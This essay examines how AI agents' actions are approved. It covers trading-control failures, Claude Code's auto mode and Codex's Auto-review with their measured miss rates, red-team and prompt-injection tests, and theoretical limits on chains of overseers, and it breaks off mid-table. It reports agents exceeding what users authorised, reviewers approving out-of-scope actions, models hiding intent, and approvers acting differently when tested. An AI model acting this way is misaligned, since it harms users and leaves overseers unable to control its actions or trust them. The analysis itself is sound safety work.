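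Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had been subject to the rule for a year when its order software failed on 1 August 2012. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had installed new code on only seven of its eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once activated it. The function was supposed to stop when it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not retested the function. When the market opened, the eighth server kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled.

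In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about 3.5 billion dollars in shares it had bought and 3.15 billion in shares it had sold without owning them. It lost over 460 million dollars.

A very simple rule could have limited the damage. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the software with those that had come in, although another part of its system had recognised that the customers' orders were complete. Knight had even set a limit of 2 million dollars on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. Had the positions grown evenly, they would have passed that limit in about a second:

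6.65 billion dollars ÷ 2,700 seconds ≈ 2.5 million dollars a second

Human supervision did poorly by comparison. Before the market opened, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. The software kept trading while engineers searched for the fault. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which activated the old function there too.

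The case shows that a human stop offers little protection at this speed, and that a legal duty to have limits does not ensure that a firm has them. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls under the new rule and found them satisfactory. According to the SEC, they mostly listed the controls and confirmed that these worked as intended, without considering what a malfunction in the order software could do. Knight had also lost nearly 7.5 million dollars in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It corrected that fault but did not look more widely. The case was the first under the rule, and Knight paid a penalty of 12 million dollars without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

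### Limits that stop nothing

A limit can also work correctly but be too high to matter. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) describes a limit of 5 million shares per order on a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, so the software would have blocked only orders larger than 63 days' normal trading. Merrill Lynch disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014, and two stocks briefly fell by 99%. After the investigation began, it reduced some other limits from 25 million shares to 50,000.

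On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London trading business meant to sell shares worth 58 million dollars but entered an order for 444 billion. The firm's system had "hard" blocks, which a trader could not override, and "soft" ones, which a trader could, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two British regulators that fined the firm. The order produced 711 alerts in a window that displayed 18 at a time. Of the 711 alerts, 65 were hard blocks, and the trader dismissed the rest without having to scroll through them.

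According to the other regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the hard blocks and the firm's other controls stopped $255 billion of the order. The remaining $189 billion (the Prudential Regulation Authority puts it at $196 billion) went to a program that began to sell it in portions. The program had sold $1.4 billion when the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the order, about 15 minutes after entering it. A hard block on the total value of an order would have stopped the whole order, and the firm's New York desk already had one.

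Soft blocks are a form of risk-based authorisation in which software detects something unusual and refers it to a person. At Citigroup the software detected the problem, but the trader clicked through the warning, much as users of Claude Code click through its prompts. A company that uses soft blocks should probably reserve them for requests that a person can judge one at a time, and set hard limits for sums that nobody could have intended.

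Rules tend to become looser because a limit that is too tight stops somebody's work and draws a complaint the same day, while one that is too loose goes unnoticed until an accident. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokers, lists the results: unreasonably high thresholds, whole types of order exempted from checks, and temporary increases with no procedure for reversing them. It recommends recording the reason for each increase and returning the limit to its original value. Hardy also saw rules grow more complex at Tymshare, where each new clause that let programs open more files made some secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a program that people needed. The final rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

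Many AI agents do not yet have rules to widen. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), an agent can typically use all of its tools, whether or not the task requires them. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) searched published software projects and found explicit permissions in 31 of 6,145 configuration files for AI agents, about 0.5%. The share was 33% among files for GitHub Actions, an older service that automates routine programming jobs. The count for agents is rough, and some teams may set permissions elsewhere, such as in an agent's private settings. Still, GitHub Actions shows that developers will write permissions down when it is a normal part of the job, although two-thirds of its files had none.

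### Situations that nobody foresaw

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that rules written in advance cannot govern systems that make judgements at machine speed. Nobody can anticipate what an agent will decide two years from now, and an agent may pursue its stated goal at the expense of things its user forgot to mention. Harm can also build up through thousands of small decisions, each defensible by itself. The paper, which is conceptual and presents no data, instead proposes continuous oversight while the systems operate.

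Knight's losses count against the general form of this claim. A working $2 million limit would have stopped the trading even if nobody had foreseen the missed server, the reused signal or the counter that Knight had moved seven years earlier. People can limit an outcome without predicting how the software will reach it. Similarly, Ibrahim and Li accept that nobody can list every action an agent might take, so they restrict the resources it can reach, for example by letting it edit proposals but not budgets. Limits on totals also catch some of the gradual harm, but only in quantities that somebody thought to count and only within one organisation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that agents from different organisations can together cause failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

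The objection is much stronger for actions inside the limits. A refund of 40 dollars to the wrong customer passes every check on amount, rate and destination. An agent told to stop the double charges could also do so by cancelling all of November's invoices, one permitted cancellation at a time. Enforcing a rule can also do harm. If the last rerun of the invoices costs 120 dollars and the agent has 90 left, the spending cap blocks the repair and the midnight billing run double-charges customers again.

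*Trident* sorts requests by how much they leave open. "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" specifies the whole action, so a rule can match it exactly. The request about the caterer leaves the action open but fixes the sender, the subject and the account that pays, so a rule can cover most of the risk. "Do what Jane's email says" specifies only where to look, and no policy can always distinguish what the user wanted from what an attacker wrote. In such cases, *Trident* requires only that a defence prevent attacks, even if the task remains unfinished.

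The billing company's three permissions also differ in how much rules can settle in advance. Limits on price, supplier and total spending cover most of what could go wrong with renting machines. Rules can also restrict the agent to a copy of the invoices without names, which removes much of the danger in reading them. But whether a change to the live software is correct depends on what the new code does, and limiting the change's size or timing does almost nothing to ensure that it is correct, so a person or another system has to read the code before it runs.

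## How well does an AI system approve the actions of another?

A language model can read a code change far faster than an engineer, and several makers of programming agents now use one as the approver. Anthropic launched auto mode for Claude Code as a preview on 24 March 2026 and opened it to all users on 10 July. OpenAI released Auto-review for its agent Codex in April.

Judging how well an AI approver works requires both its miss rate, the share of harmful requests it lets through, and its false-block rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses.

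### Auto-review, step by step

Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in its project folder and run local commands, but cannot use the network. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes what happens when the agent needs to do more than this. Suppose the billing company uses Codex for its repair. The agent can rewrite and test a copy of the invoice software without asking anyone. To download a package or change a file in another folder, it must request permission to leave the sandbox, and the request goes to a second Codex agent instead of the employee.

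This reviewer gets a shortened record of the session, with the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, the relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's private reasoning. It can look up missing facts, though it rarely does. Its policy is to refuse requests that would send secrets to untrusted destinations, search for passwords, weaken security broadly or risk irreversible damage. A company can add its own rules.

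After a refusal, the agent receives the reasons and an instruction not to seek the same result by another route. It must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can approve one retry of a refused action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer with the user's approval attached. The reviewer can refuse again if the policy does not let users override that kind of refusal, so the model's decision can prevail over the user's.

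*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains why OpenAI uses a separate agent to review actions. The main agent is trained to complete the task, so it may treat an approval as one more obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. In the paper's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the main agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

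Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times, so Auto-review reduced interruptions by a factor of 240. The snapshot does not show how many of the 713 approvals were correct.

### Auto mode, step by step

Claude Code does not need a sandbox to use auto mode. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the software takes each action through a fixed order of checks, with a few exceptions at each stage:

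1. The user's own rules come first, so a ban stops the action and a permission lets it through. Auto mode sets aside very broad permissions, such as one for any Python program.
2. Reading files and editing those in the project folder go ahead without review.
3. Everything else, including most shell commands and network requests, goes to a classifier, a separate model that allows or blocks the action.
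4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent learns which rule it broke and may try something else.

The classifier works in two stages, which Anthropic described in March. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the requests it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before it answers.

Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite choices about what the approver should read. Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations or tool results, so those explanations cannot influence its decision, and hostile text on a web page cannot reach it directly. A separate program scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

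The default rules now block dozens of kinds of action, including changing live systems, mass-deleting cloud storage, granting new permissions and merging code that no human has approved. In an example Anthropic gives from its own staff's use, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The classifier compared the role with the request and blocked the action.

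Users can lift some of these blocks in conversation, but they have to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, and the approval normally covers one action. They can also add bans. If the employee tells the billing agent not to touch the live software until Monday, the classifier will block an attempt on Sunday even if the agent has decided it no longer needs to wait. However, the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation, and in a long session the software may shorten that record and lose the message. Anthropic therefore recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

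Auto mode also reviews a task before the agent hands it to a helper. Inside the helper's session, the agent's instruction appears in place of the user's message, so a task the user never requested would look fully authorised.

After blocking three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the software goes back to asking the user for approval. Some automatic runs have no user to ask. The March version ended these runs, while the current version refuses the action and lets the agent continue. The software also refuses an action if the classifier fails to return a verdict.

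Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code, and in October it announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. In OpenAI's desktop app, people have to enable Auto-review in the settings, and OpenAI's *权限* ("Permissions") warns that Auto-review can make mistakes.

### Results on test sets

Anthropic's figures from March describe an earlier state of auto mode. On 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17%, or about nine, of 52 real cases in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also include only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

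The first stage alone would have missed 6.6% of those cases and blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to about a twentieth of that rate but more than doubled the misses. Anthropic chose that balance for everyone who used the default settings.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed change to shared code). The classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, which the user had not mentioned.

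The August results include attacks by an outside red team, a group that tries to defeat a system to find its weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether code was being sent to a public destination, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

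That figure covers both attacks that Apollo Research had shared with Anthropic and attacks it had withheld. Among the withheld attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. This is good evidence that Anthropic had not simply tuned the classifier to known attacks. The attacks were deliberately hard, though, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

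Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. In the flagged sessions from May and June, 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious unintended harm, compared with 6.3% of those with manual approval, and the gap persisted at every level of severity. But a model graded both the harm and how clearly the user had asked for it. If that model applies the classifier's standard for what a user has authorised, it will miss some of the same mistakes.

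OpenAI tested Auto-review mostly on synthetic cases, because truly dangerous requests are rare in its own traffic. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer caught 90.3% of overreaching actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also caught 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection in three categories of attack. When they added other categories, including destructive deletions, the figure fell to 90.2%, though they considered many of the additional actions it missed too minor to block. On the hard version of MonitoringBench, the rate was 96.1%, but a session counted as caught if the reviewer would have refused at least one action in it.

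The test of false blocks has a different weakness. It used requests that OpenAI's staff had approved, and Auto-review approved 99.1% of them. The test treats the staff's approval as the right answer, so if a tired employee had approved a harmful request, Auto-review would have been marked correct for approving it too.

Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security" and report that both human and automated testers misled it into approving commands. They also do not present it as a defence against a model that hides its intent. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

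In July, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products directly. It ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. This is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approver. It is better evidence about Auto-review, since 19.03% of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without it, so the reviewer stopped about two in three of the attacks that would have worked. OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

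### Ninety-seven harmful actions a day

A detection rate of 90.3% sounds high until an approver serves very many agents. Suppose the users of one product together set off 10 million actions a day, one in 10,000 of them harmful, and the approver catches 90.3% of the harmful ones:

harmful actions = 10,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 1,000 a day

harmful actions that pass = 1,000 × (1 − 0.903) = 97 a day

The figure of one in 10,000 is an assumption, and the result rises or falls with it. The calculation also assumes that every harmful action reaches the approver. In OpenAI's snapshot, 93% of actions never reached it. The sandbox limited what those actions could do, but an agent can still ruin the files in its own project folder.

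At the 0.4% false-block rate that Anthropic measured in March, the approver would refuse about 40,000 harmless actions a day and catch 903 harmful ones, or about 44 false alarms for each real danger. A person who had to check every refusal would soon learn to click "allow". Both companies instead return the refusal to the agent, which can often find another way after one wasted attempt.

### Permission that nobody wrote down

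The figure of 97 holds only if real requests resemble OpenAI's synthetic ones. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, as well as Alibaba's Qwen Code, on 128 routine maintenance tasks. The approvers let through 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. At those rates, they would let through between 540 and 930 of the 1,000 harmful actions each day.

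The tasks were ambiguous by design. In one, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of work tickets. Under the answer key, the agent could delete only the user's own files, but the user didn't mention this limit. The agent proposed to delete a colleague's files too, and the approver agreed.

Yang and colleagues then stated the scope of each request in an added sentence, for example that the agent may delete only files in the development area that belong to Alex and to one named component. They asked the approvers to judge the same recorded actions again, with and without that sentence.

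| Product | Miss rate, original request | Miss rate, scope stated | False-block rate, original request | False-block rate, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. The approver could not have known these rules, and a careful engineer with the same information would also have had to guess. The high miss rates are therefore due more to missing instructions than to poor judgement. They still matter, because people often leave such limits out of their requests, and Anthropic had traced most of its own misses in March to the same question of what the user had consented to.

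A stronger model did not solve the problem. When Yang and colleagues gave the recorded requests to a larger model from the same company, misses did not decrease with Codex or Qwen Code. With Claude Code, they dropped from 10 in 24 to 1 in 24, but only because the larger model declined to answer at the second stage and the software treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

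Stating the scope also kept the agents from proposing out-of-scope actions. They proposed none in 384 repeat runs with the added sentence, so on this test a clear instruction did more good than any approver. But the sentences came from the answer key and were complete and correct, while a busy employee's would often have gaps or mistakes.

Even when the scope was clear, Codex's reviewer sometimes approved actions outside it. The reviewer rates separately how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, but approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. This was a mistake, because a small or reversible effect does not make an action authorised.

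Repeated tests can also give different answers. Claude Code's approver judged the same 24 out-of-scope actions on three occasions and missed 13, 10 and 16 of them. If an approver catches a certain harmful request nine times in ten, and each verdict is independent, an agent that tries three times has a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of getting through. That is a good reason to stop an agent after a few refusals. The programming tool Cursor has its own AI approver, also called Auto-review. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak describe running test cases repeatedly to find those where its verdict changes. In those cases, they usually found that the policy was too vague.

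Other differences between tests and use are harder to fix with better instructions. Attackers can adapt to an approver once they encounter it, while a test set stays the same. Developers also replace both the approving model and the model whose actions it reviews. Auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, so the 17% figure comes from a system that most users no longer have.

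### What the approver cannot see

Approvers sometimes miss out-of-scope actions because they cannot see the relevant tool results. For example, a command to cancel a computing job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appeared in earlier search results. Yang and colleagues tested ten model settings under a common procedure, with the scope stated. The approvers missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they could not see tool results and 4% when they could.

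This finding counts against Anthropic's decision to withhold tool results from its classifier. Anthropic withheld them partly because they can contain hostile text, but also because in its own tests the classifier did worse on overreaching actions when it could read the agent's messages and tool results. The two findings come from different models and tasks, and the best choice may depend on how clearly the user has stated the limits. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) treats the question as open. An approver with too little information has to guess, while too much adds cost and delay and gives an attacker a way to manipulate it.

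Reading the whole session would still not reveal what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. The command takes its instructions from a file in the project, so in one project it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, while in another it deletes the source code and its history. Cursor's approver can open such files before it decides, which helps if the harm is visible there.

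Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before another model reviews it. Caper saves the state of a sandbox without network access, runs the command there, and gives the reviewing model a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and the connections it tried to make. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the saved state and sends the agent the reason.

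Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which harm was hidden inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Harm occurred in 7.8% of these tasks with Caper, compared with at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. In matching tasks where the tool was harmless, Caper blocked the necessary command 1.0% of the time. On a second set of 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and at least 14.8% with each of the others.

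The billing company could use this method for the change that fixed rules handled worst, by running the new invoice software on a copy of November's data. The approver could then see doubled charges before they reached any customer. But the method works only while every effect stays inside the sandbox, so it can't be used to test a payment to a real supplier, which the system could not take back.

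### Better than a tired person

The argument for delegating approval to a model starts from how people behave. Trębacz and colleagues describe Codex users avoiding prompts or clicking through them, as Claude Code users do. For these users, the alternative to an AI approver is almost no review. The model does not tire, and in Anthropic's study it blocked far more dangerous commands than the 1,053 testers did. It also interrupts people less often. Gomes and McPeak report that Cursor's approver blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that only about 7% of chats involve any interruption.

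The weakness of this argument is its standard of comparison. Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". If the testers had judged the 1,000 harmful actions in the example above and caught 13.6%, as they did in the study, 864 would have passed. Ninety-seven is far fewer, but it may still be too many if the actions include payments or changes to live software. In March, Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully. The billing company could decide how many wrong invoices it can tolerate and test the approver against that number, rather than compare it with a tired person.

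The other objection is concentration. One model can make the same mistake at a thousand companies on the same day, whereas their engineers would overlook different things. Whoever finds a way to mislead the model can try the same method on every customer. The developer also decides how many misses to accept in return for fewer interruptions, as Anthropic did in March, and most customers will probably keep the default. Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers.

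Central control also has advantages. When Apollo Research found weaknesses in auto mode, Anthropic could correct them for everyone, whereas nobody can retrain a thousand engineers in two weeks. Companies can also add stricter rules to either product. These measures reduce the danger but don't remove it, because customers still depend on the same model for every request the rules leave to judgement. Using several makers' models would help only if the models made different mistakes.

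Some companies are extending this kind of delegation to decisions that used to require a second person. Many software teams require at least one reviewer to approve a pull request before it joins the shared code. GitHub, a code-hosting site, announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that its AI reviewer can give an approval that counts towards this requirement. The setting is off by default, and the approval lapses if somebody changes the code afterwards. If the billing company's administrator turned the setting on and only one approval was required, a change to the live billing software could meet the requirement without any engineer having read it.

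## Who approves the approver?

If an AI reviewer can admit a change to the live billing software that no engineer has read, somebody must first have judged the reviewer fit for the job. The problem of justifying that judgement is much older than AI. *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the Nobel lecture of the economist Hurwicz (2007), traces it to the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought it useless to put wives under guard because nobody could trust the guards. Plato had been more hopeful. A character in his *Republic* calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

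An AI approver needs an approver of its own, which needs another, and so on. If this regress has no end, trusting AI to approve AI only moves the problem of oversight up a level.

### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent needs an approver, because it can do harm and nobody can be sure that it won't.
2. Only another AI system is fast enough to approve what the agent does.
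3. An AI system able to judge the agent raises the same doubts as the agent.
4. Anything that raises those doubts needs an approver.

The approver therefore needs its own approver, which must also be an AI system and needs an approver in turn. The chain either goes on for ever, loops back on itself, or stops at an unapproved system.

The argument assumes that the agent needs an approver, which is true for only some of its actions. Fixed rules and sandboxes make many others safe enough to go ahead, and in OpenAI's illustrative snapshot 93% of actions never reached the reviewer. But the remaining 7% would include the change to the live billing software, so the argument still applies to the actions that matter most.

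People have time to approve the approver, even when they can't keep pace with the requests it reviews. The billing company's approver may have to answer 50 requests a minute, but whoever approves it doesn't have to confirm each answer. They decide which model reviews requests, under what policy and after what tests, perhaps a few times a year.

People can also check a sample of the approver's work. At 50 requests a minute, it makes 72,000 decisions a day. Spending a minute on each, an engineer could check 300 of them, chosen at random, in five hours. If all 300 were correct, the engineer could be about 95% confident that the error rate was below 1%. But a 1% error rate would still mean 720 wrong decisions a day. Sampling can therefore expose common faults but not rare ones, and only if the engineer recognises mistakes, which most of Anthropic's testers did not.

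The claim that the approver raises "the same doubts" combines two worries, that the approver may not be good enough and that it may work against the people it serves. An approver that can only answer yes or no has less power than the agent. It cannot rent machines or rewrite code, so harm requires a bad proposal as well as a bad approval. A simpler model is also less likely to be capable of elaborate deception, though it is easier to deceive. Doubts about the agent and the approver are most alike when one model does both jobs. Codex's reviewer is a second Codex agent, so a flaw that leads the first agent to propose a harmful action could also lead the reviewer to allow it.

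The last premise is too strong. There must be some reason to trust a doubtful system, but that reason could be a test, a proof or a design that limits the damage, as well as another approver. The argument still shows that a chain of approvers cannot create trust by itself, because trust in the top approver has to come from outside the chain, but it does not show that AI approval is worthless.

### What no tower of supervisors can prove

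Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, states the regress as a theorem. The proof starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result: if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has that property.

No procedure can always recognise whether a program is safe. Suppose a program runs a calculation and deletes all the company's invoices if the calculation ever finishes. The program is safe only if the calculation never finishes, so a procedure that could always recognise safe programs could also always determine whether a calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

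Gumbau Mezquita then considers systems that rewrite themselves. Let Φ(x) be the next version of program x. The change preserves x's safety status if:

x is safe ⟺ Φ(x) is safe

If the next version's behaviour depends only on what the current version does, then whether the next change preserves a program's safety status is also a property of the program's behaviour. Rice's theorem then applies again, so no procedure can decide this in advance for every program.

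The final step is a tower of supervisors, in which M₁ supervises the agent M₀, M₂ supervises M₁, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to assess everything a general system might do must itself be a general system. If it also rewrites itself, and some of its possible changes turn a safe system into an unsafe one, no general procedure can certify that it will remain a good supervisor. The same is true of any supervisor added above it. Every finite tower therefore ends in a system that nobody has certified, and every assurance about M₀ depends on that system. Weaker supervisors don't solve the problem, because they inspect only part of a system's behaviour, and a change can break the rules entirely outside that part.

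The theorem is about certainty, and it covers systems that keep rewriting themselves without restriction. The billing company's approver is a fixed version of a model, and the company could insist on testing any replacement. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people could in principle certify one fixed, finite system by searching through everything it might do. In practice, the search may be impossibly long, as it is for chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions. Freezing the approver therefore avoids the theorem but may leave a check that nobody can finish. The theorem also does not show that any particular approver will fail, which Gumbau Mezquita describes as an empirical question about the system concerned.

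An approver also doesn't have to decide every case. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no checker for general systems can approve everything safe, never approve anything unsafe, and answer in a reasonable time. But a gate doesn't have to approve everything safe. It can approve only what it can check and refuse the rest. For example, the billing company could install a gate that accepts changes to a table of tax rates, within set bounds, and rejects all other code, so the gate never has to work out what an arbitrary program will do.

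Gumbau Mezquita dismisses checkers that sometimes reject correct behaviour, arguing that they fail even without an adversary. This treats blocking a good action as equally bad as letting a harmful one through. When the gate refuses a sound repair, the company loses time but can ask an engineer to look at it, whereas a harmful change that gets through may be impossible to undo. Refusing good actions does make the agent less useful, and the gate will refuse more of them as the agent's work becomes more varied.

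### What tests can establish

The regress also appears in a theory that has nothing to do with the limits of computation. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starts from the principle that nobody can judge a difference they cannot perceive. Each evaluator A sorts everything it might see into groups whose members look alike to it. Two items s and t fall in the same group when:

P_A(s) = P_A(t)

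Here P_A(s) is what A perceives when shown s. Anything that A concludes must be the same for s and t.

Mahran gives the example of a judge who marks worked solutions but reads only the final digit. With ten possible digits and either valid or flawed reasoning, there are 20 kinds of solution, but the judge can distinguish only ten. An examinee who mistakes an 8 for a 3 will give the same reply to both, so the judge will catch the error. However, an examinee who can recognise flawed reasoning may submit the same answers as one who cannot, and the judge cannot tell them apart. Tests can therefore show that an examinee draws certain distinctions, but not that it draws no others.

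An agent faces the same limit when judging its supervisor. It may notice something the supervisor misses, but it can confirm that the supervisor sees more than it does only if the supervisor chooses to demonstrate this. A more perceptive evaluator could test the supervisor, but that evaluator would also need testing. Mahran concludes that the regress "has no privileged end point", whether the evaluators are people or models.

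According to the theory, behaviour alone cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, such as the ability to hide a fault in code. This matters less for approvers than it might seem, because the billing company mostly needs to know that its approver has an ability, which tests can establish. For example, they can show that it can distinguish a command that deletes a copy of the invoices from one that deletes the originals.

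Repeating the test makes a lucky pass unlikely. If the approver cannot distinguish the two commands, it allows each with the same probability *p*, so the chance that it allows the harmless one and blocks the dangerous one is:

p × (1 − p) ≤ 1/4

The chance of passing five such rounds is at most (1/4)⁵, or less than one in a thousand, if the verdicts are independent.

A pass still doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use. An approver might recognise that it is under test and draw the distinction only then. The test will also fail to reveal a new kind of attack if neither the approver nor the engineer who designs the test recognises it. Mahran recommends adding a source of evidence that the model cannot influence, such as a log it cannot write to. If somebody compares the sources, the model can then hide only what all the sources outside its control miss. In the billing company, the database's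 own count of changed rows could expose a false report from the agent.

### Löb's theorem and trust between equals

An approver might also have to approve its own successor. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which presents research by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, studies agents that approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. It describes an obstacle to this in mathematical logic.

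Suppose approver A allows an action only if it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. A must now decide whether to hand its job to B, a faster system with the same axioms and the same rule. It cannot work through every request that B will ever receive, so it needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe. A seems to rely on this principle already. However, the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that, for any statement φ:

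if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T proves φ

Suppose an approver, A, reasons from a set of axioms, T. A could approve an equal by proving from T that whatever T proves is true. But A would then also have to prove that if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, so A cannot approve an equal this way if T is consistent. A could approve a successor with weaker axioms if T includes the assumption that those axioms are reliable. That successor could approve only a still weaker one, so each handover would reduce what the approver can prove.

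*Tiling Agents*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, calls this inability to establish trust the Löbian obstacle. In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 paper, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares explained why A cannot avoid it by predicting B's decisions one by one. If A could predict in detail what a more intelligent successor would do, A would already be as intelligent as the successor. A therefore has to reason about B in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares used formal proof because it was the best available model of such reasoning, but they thought real agents were unlikely to rely on it entirely.

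Today's AI approvers don't work by proof, so Löb's theorem does not prevent one Claude model from approving another's actions. People also trust their own future judgement without proving that it is sound. The obstacle becomes more serious if a system replaces itself very many times, because small risks add up. If each replacement has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong, the chance that a million in a row go right is:

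(1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.37

Proof would avoid this accumulation, but Löb's theorem blocks the most direct way to get it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical workarounds, but say these only partly address the underlying puzzles.

### Oversight in small steps

Even if certainty is out of reach, people can still ask how likely a chain of oversight is to work. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies a chain in which a weak model that people already trust oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger model.

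Each step is a game between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. Engels and colleagues rate the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess, and the overseer's chance of winning is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G) ÷ 400))

E_G is the overseer's rating in that game and E_H is its opponent's. Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, while an overseer 400 points behind has one chance in eleven, or about 9%. Every step must succeed, so the chance for a chain of n steps is:

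p(chain) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Adding steps narrows the gap at each one but also creates more opportunities to fail. Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, and that skill in the game rises point for point with general ability. Suppose also that the game favours overseers, so that an overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. The formula then gives these results:

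| Steps | Opponent's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 points | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 0 points | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | −200 points | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | −300 points | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are better than one or eight, but even then the chain fails two times in three. Without the overseer's 400-point advantage, a single step would be best, with a success rate of about 1%. Intermediate overseers help only if the task favours the overseer when the two sides are equally able.

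Engels and colleagues fitted their model to four games played by language models. They then calculated the chance of success, with the best number of steps, against a system rated 400 points higher on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models that they used to measure general ability.

| Game | The overseer's task | Success with a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% |
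| Mafia | Find the one hostile player in a group through discussion and votes | 13.5% |
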